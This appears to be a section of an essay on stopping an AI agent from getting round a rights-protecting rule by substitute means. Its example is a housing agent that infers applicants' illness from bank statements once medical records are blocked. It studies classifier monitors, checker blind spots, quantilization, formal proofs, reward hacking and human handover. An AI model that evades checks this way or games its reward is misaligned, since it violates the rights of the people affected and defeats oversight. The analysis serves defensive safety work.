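A test of auto mode gives some evidence that fixes can generalise, although these fixes were to the checker. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier against Apollo Research's attacks, the classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed. It still missed the rest, along with about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic made most of the improvement by giving the classifier more information, so the test provides little evidence about learning from examples alone.

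### Choosing at random among good options

Much of the risk in the calculations comes from always taking the best option, so another response is to optimise less. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced *quantilization*, a method by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that is reasonably safe on average, ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1).

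*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely to be safe, but a hard search for an extreme apple might select only bad ones. More precisely, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution, as Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*.

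Of the candidates that pass the check, 6.8% violate the right, so this limits the probability of a violation to 0.068/q. If the agent picks from the top half (q = 0.5), the risk is at most about 14%, compared with 67% for always taking the best of 20. If it picks from the top tenth (q = 0.1), the limit is 68%, which guarantees no improvement over taking the best. The order of the steps also matters. If the agent ranked all 20 candidates first and submitted only the top five to the check, all five would violate the right, including any that passed.

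The method also depends on where the distribution comes from, which in Carey's case is human demonstrations. He assumes that the demonstrators do little harm that the stated goal leaves out. If that harm averages k and the effects the goal leaves out can only be harmful, the quantilizer's average is at most k/q. But if caseworkers have often looked through bank statements to see who seems ill, an agent that draws on their past decisions may do so up to 1/q times as often. *When to use quantilization* adds that people must put everything important into either the goal or the demonstrations, and leaves open how many real tasks meet this condition.

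Carey tested quantilization on a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game, giving the agents a flawed measure of success in each. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents scored well on the flawed measure and badly on the true one, and quantilizers beat them in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than simply imitating the demonstrations on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. These results matched the theory poorly, since it gave a guarantee only for pinball.

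Another objection is lost performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that optimising less would restrict all of an agent's planning, and that the benefit is unlikely to justify the loss. The loss may be tolerable when choosing among a few alternatives after a flag. If the association has only A and B left, choosing between them at random loses half a flat on average compared with always choosing A.

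A more basic problem is that a right is a claim not to be wronged, rather than a claim to a low probability of being wronged. Cutting the risk to 14% is worthwhile, but an applicant whose illness the association still uncovers has the same complaint as before. Quantilization can limit the damage from a checker's mistakes, but it can't replace a rule that excludes C.

### Understanding the reason for a rule

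Someone who knows why a rule exists can usually apply it to cases its author didn't foresee. A child scolded for breaking a white vase knows not to break a blue one either. A language model that understands why applicants object to the association opening their medical records might likewise reject C without a separate rule about bank statements.

Arbital replies that a phrase such as "not in a harmful way" seems simple only to people who already share the relevant values. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it covers has no simple chemical description, so a few examples of what to avoid are unlikely to specify everything their author cares about. This argument is strong against hand-written penalties but weaker against language models, which have learned from a vast amount of text what people call poisonous and what they regard as private.

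There is also some evidence that language models generalise beyond the cases they train on. Training on one broad principle, to do what is best for humanity, can improve a model's behaviour in many situations. Explanations also help during a task, as they did when Mou and colleagues gave an agent the checker's full feedback. But broad generalisation can also be harmful, as when training a model on insecure code makes it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code.

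An AI system may also understand a reason without acting on it. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models find more sophisticated ways to score well without doing what people intended. If understanding were enough, we would expect the opposite. The housing agent might correctly explain why medical records are private and still propose C if its training had rewarded only the number of flats filled. Understanding the reason better might even help it predict which substitutes the checker would overlook.

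The reason should therefore guide both the agent's choice and the checker's verdict. The association could ask the checker, for each alternative, whether an applicant who objected to the flagged plan would have the same objection to this one. For C, the answer is yes, because the association would still learn about her illness without her permission. Because the question doesn't mention medical records, pharmacies or bank statements, the checker can use it to catch a substitute that nobody had listed. But the checker has to know that pharmacy payments reveal illness. If it runs on a model similar to the agent's, it may lack that knowledge when the agent does.

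## Checking an alternative before and after it is carried out

Suppose the housing agent now proposes option B, ranking the 200 applicants by the need they have declared. B looks safe, but C would also look safe to a checker that searched only for medical records. The association can run seven checks on any alternative:

1. Restate the right as the interest it protects.
2. Check the whole plan, including the steps that haven't changed.
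3. Look for affected people the flag didn't mention.
4. Use a second checker that doesn't share the proposer's errors.
5. Ask the people whose right it is.
6. Take reversible steps first.
7. Measure what happened.

The order of the checks matters because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody can ask a person about her right before working out that the plan affects her.

### The interest, the plan and the people

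The rule about medical records is meant to keep the association from learning of a person's illness without that person's permission. Restated this way, the right covers C, but it can be too broad. An applicant who comes to a viewing in a wheelchair reveals something about her health, and the association doesn't wrong her by noticing. The restated right therefore needs a few examples of what it allows.

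Two steps that are harmless separately can violate a right together. Suppose the agent publishes the ranking under reference numbers, with the points each applicant received for disability. Later it emails everyone a viewing schedule that lists names beside the same numbers. Anyone with both documents can work out who is disabled. Anthropic's classifier applies a similar principle to code. It treats a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the program.

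B also affects people other than those mentioned in the flag. The declared-need form might have a comments box, where one applicant has written that her brother, who will live with her, has schizophrenia. He hasn't agreed to the association using his illness in a ranking. The agent could avoid this by using only the tick-box answers about rooms and access.

Raman, Chabot and Popken, in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, give a method for finding such people. Evaluators start with a specific use of a model and trace how its output could affect someone's rights. They then consider how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, how likely it is and whether anyone could put it right. The researchers developed this method for evaluating models, but the same questions suit a single plan.

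The search should cover other rights too. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Samway, Takagi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write scenarios, each meant to limit one right. Many of the scenarios limited others as well, and related rights often appeared together. A checker that tests an alternative only against the flagged right would miss limits on other rights.

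### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 17% of violations, and the system blocks an alternative if either flags it. The table shows how often both miss the same violation. The cases between independent and identical errors use correlations from Hossain and colleagues' study.

| Correlation between errors | Where it comes from | Both miss a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 2.9% |
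| 0.07 | A leading model and a smaller open-weight one | 3.9% |
| 0.21 | Ten judges built from five smaller models | 5.9% |
| 0.56 | Three leading models from different companies | 10.8% |
| 1 | Identical errors | 17% |

The 3.9% is optimistic, because the smaller models made far more errors than the leading ones.

Giving either checker a veto works better here than a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of models on legal questions, reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A veto lets one correct objection block an action even when the other checkers would have outvoted it. It also causes more false alarms. Two checkers that each block 0.4% of permissible actions could together block up to 0.8%, and 15 could block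 up to 6%.

Agreement between checkers is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, their answer matched the majority view 90.9% of the time. If nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy had all agreed, their answer would have matched it about 99.99% of the time. At the average correlation Kohli measured, even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

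It is difficult to get model judges to make independent errors. On Hossain and colleagues' main dataset, the errors of judges with different prompt styles were as similar as those of judges with the same style. Adding a different type of judge, such as a decision model, may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors.

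A more promising second checker would use different information. An ordinary program could list every data source a plan uses and check how each applicant agreed the association could use it. It would block C because the applicants supplied their bank statements only to show that they could pay the rent. The program wouldn't need a rule saying that pharmacy payments reveal illness. It would miss other things, such as a health problem mentioned in an email, but a language model might catch those.

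The second checker also has to be accurate. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the classifier and the testers judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The classifier missed 116 of them, and the testers approved 110 of those, so adding a tester would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers added little because they missed 86% of all 1,053 commands, not because they shared the classifier's blind spots. The correlation between their errors and the classifier's was only about 0.09.

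### How language models judge limits on human rights

If the second checker is a language model, the association needs to know how consistently it judges rights. Samway and colleagues provide some evidence. They tested eleven models on 144 scenarios in each of eight languages, or 1,152 in total. In each scenario, a government limits a right from one of 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, either slightly or severely, in ordinary times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. They scored the responses from 1 (strongly rejecting the government's action) to 5 (strongly endorsing it).

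The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones, though there were exceptions within these groups. Property, which Bajgar and Horenovsky include in their minimum set of negative rights, was among the rights the models most readily accepted limits on, while freedom from torture was among those the models protected most.

Language made a large difference, with most models endorsing limits more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The difference was largest for GPT-3.5, an old model, whose average rose from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. The scenarios described the same actions in every language, so at least some of these judgements must be wrong, whichever view of the rights is correct.

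The results also depended on how the models were asked to answer. None of the eleven models differed significantly from a small group of human raters when choosing a number, but nine did when they wrote a paragraph that GPT-4.1 then scored. At least seven of those nine leaned towards endorsing limits.

Claims of an emergency also raised endorsement, particularly after natural disasters, as did instructions about the model's role. In English, telling models to defend government authority instead of individual rights raised their average score by 3.10 on a scale whose lowest and highest scores are four points apart. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 without such instructions and almost 5 when told to defend government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 was least affected, but still averaged 2.4 in that role.

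Samway and colleagues queried the models between June and October 2025, so newer models may do better. The four human raters were students, and they gave exactly the same score only 21% of the time. The scores also don't measure how often a model misses a violation, because international law permits some limits on many rights.

Even so, the results suggest that questions to a checker should be mainly about facts. "Would this plan let the association learn of anyone's illness without that person's permission?" is a better question than "Is this plan acceptable?", which could lead the checker to weigh the right against the goal. The association should test the question's wording and language before use and then keep them fixed. The checker should also ignore an emergency that only the agent has reported, much as auto mode hides the agent's explanations from its classifier. If the checker gives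 no verdict, the system should block the plan. When Samway and colleagues first tried using Claude Sonnet 4 to score responses, it refused more than half the time.

### What a formal proof would establish

All these checks can miss a violation. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose systems that come with a proof or a reliable limit on the probability of failure. Such a system has three parts:

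- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

Their main argument is that tests can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof covers every case in the formal model, including substitutes that nobody has listed. Defending against the nearest unblocked strategy requires that coverage.

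In the housing case, a verifier could prove that the ranking program receives only tick-box answers from the declared-need forms. That would exclude C and every other outside source of data. Proving that the association never learns of an illness without permission is much harder, because someone would have to define "learn" and "illness" and model what a caseworker might infer from a request for a ground-floor flat. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with "harm", which has disputed borderline cases. They suggest using simpler stand-ins for such concepts, but a stand-in can leave the kind of gap between the rule and the right that C exploits.

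The world model can also be wrong. If its chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, an n-step plan that provably meets the specification will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% and 200 steps, that lower bound is only 82%.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that an inexact world model can still be useful if it errs on the side of caution. The housing model could assume that every outside document reveals an illness. The proof would then hold without anyone working out what each document reveals, but the agent could not use many harmless documents. The essay also recommends monitoring the running system and switching to a cautious backup if events depart from the model.

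One critic comments that the approach suits closed, well-understood settings, which exclude natural language, and that a true guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The housing agent reads letters and writes emails, so the objection about language is strong. The one about monitoring is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring can reveal when it isn't.

*Containment Verification* (2026) takes a narrower approach and proves properties of an agent's actions that hold whatever the language model behind them does. It covers only properties that someone can state in terms of defined actions and the modelled state, and the proof applies to a model of the software rather than the running program. The paper also identifies a failure in which the verifier accepts the specification but nothing monitors safety when the program runs. Similarly, a proof that the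 housing agent never opens a record marked "no consent" does not protect anyone if nobody marks the records.

Better world models would let proofs cover more, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that they remain hard to build. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that even with an accurate model, errors in a system's observations or memory can lead to unsafe decisions. For now, proofs are most useful for controlling which data and tools an agent can reach, while people and other checkers judge what the data reveal.

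### Asking, keeping steps reversible and measuring

If the checkers can't settle whether someone would object, the association can ask that person. It should state what information it would use, how it would use it, and what happens if the person says no, because a vague request leaves unclear what the person has agreed to. In the example, the brother has to answer for himself. A panel of tenants could warn the association that people would dislike some use of the comments box, but it couldn't waive anyone's claim. If asking would itself do harm, as when a letter about a diagnosis would arrive at a shared address, the agent should choose an alternative that doesn't need the answer.

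Reversible steps give people time to find mistakes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a kind of control system in which an advanced controller may act only while a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety. The housing agent could likewise draft a ranking and show each applicant her own points, then wait three days for corrections before sending any offers. A caseworker could change the result until the offers go out.

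The association also needs a way to judge which steps are reversible. In a review of real coding sessions, Anthropic scored harm on a scale from 0 (a fully reversible change in the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). A scale for rights would have to account for whether the right-holder could recover what she lost.

After the allocation, counting the filled flats is easy, but finding out whether the association learned of someone's illness is harder, because applicants can't complain about something they don't know happened. The association should log every file the agent opens and compare the log with the approved plan.

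An independent auditor could also test the result. Some applicants might volunteer to tell the auditor, but not the association, about their health. If ill volunteers rank higher than healthy ones with the same declared need, the agent may have used another source of health information. With 200 applicants, this test would detect only a large effect.

In its review, Anthropic also scored how explicitly the user had asked for each harmful action. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Reviewers checking for rights violations should find out whether the right-holder agreed, because the user may have requested the violation. If the association finds a violation, it should tell the people affected, correct what it can and compensate them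 for the rest.

### Testing the checker on substitutes

None of the tests described so far measures how often a checker approves a violating substitute after it has denied the original plan. Researchers could build one as follows:

1. Collect plans in which the agent's own method violates a right, and record whose right it is and what interest it protects.
2. Write substitutes that violate the same right by other means, such as a different data source, an inference, a third party or pressure to consent.
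3. Write similar substitutes that are permissible, such as using the pharmacy payments of an applicant who has freely agreed.
4. Have several people label the substitutes without knowing which are which, and keep those on which they agree.
5. Deny the original plan, present each substitute to the checker and record its verdict.

The test needs permissible substitutes to expose a checker that blocks everything after a denial, since such a checker would have a miss rate of zero. Researchers should run the test both with and without the denial in the checker's history, because TRIAD leaves rejected proposals out. They should also include substitutes that agents find themselves, which may be harder to detect than those people write. They should keep some kinds of substitute out of development, because success on familiar cases may not carry over to new ones, as it did not for some of the fairer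 lending models.

Even if a checker misses no violations in testing, it takes many trials to show that its miss rate is low. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the upper 95% confidence bound on the miss rate. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore requires about 300 violating substitutes with no misses, or about 475 with one miss. If Anthropic's classifier had caught all 52 real oversteps, the result would have shown only that its miss rate was probably below 6%.

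The trials also have to differ from one another. Suppose the 300 substitutes consist of 30 methods with ten versions of each, and the checker's errors on versions of the same method have a correlation of 0.5. The formula Hossain and colleagues use for judges shows that the 300 trials are equivalent to about 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 independent ones. Finding no misses would then support only a claim that the miss rate is below about 5.5%.

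In the earlier example, where six of the 20 candidates violate someone's rights, a 1% miss rate would cut the chance of a violation from 67% to about 6% (1 − 0.99⁶). The remaining risk is still a good reason to limit how widely an agent searches.

### When to stop and hand over

The system should stop and hand the task to a person when:

- the checkers have rejected three proposals because of the same right, even if they came at different steps;
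- the checkers disagree about an action that nobody can reverse;
- the alternative needs someone's consent and the agent can't reach that person;
- no remaining alternative achieves the minimum, such as filling eight flats;
- the log shows that the agent has departed from the approved plan.

Counting rejections per right is stricter than counting them per step. With a limit of three at each step, an agent could receive 20 rejections over a ten-step plan, two at each step, without being stopped. If the checker misses 17% of violations and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 violating proposals passes is about 98%.

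Handing the decision to a person works only if that person has time to think. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they received more approval requests, and many users avoid the requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had turned off the permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a command.

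The association should therefore limit how many requests each caseworker receives and occasionally send a harmless test request that describes a known violation. If caseworkers start approving these, they are receiving too many requests or too little information. Each real request should contain the restated right, the rejected proposals, one complete alternative with its drawbacks, and the deadline. If the caseworker doesn't reply, the agent may finish the steps she has already approved, but it shouldn't treat her silence as approval of the next step.
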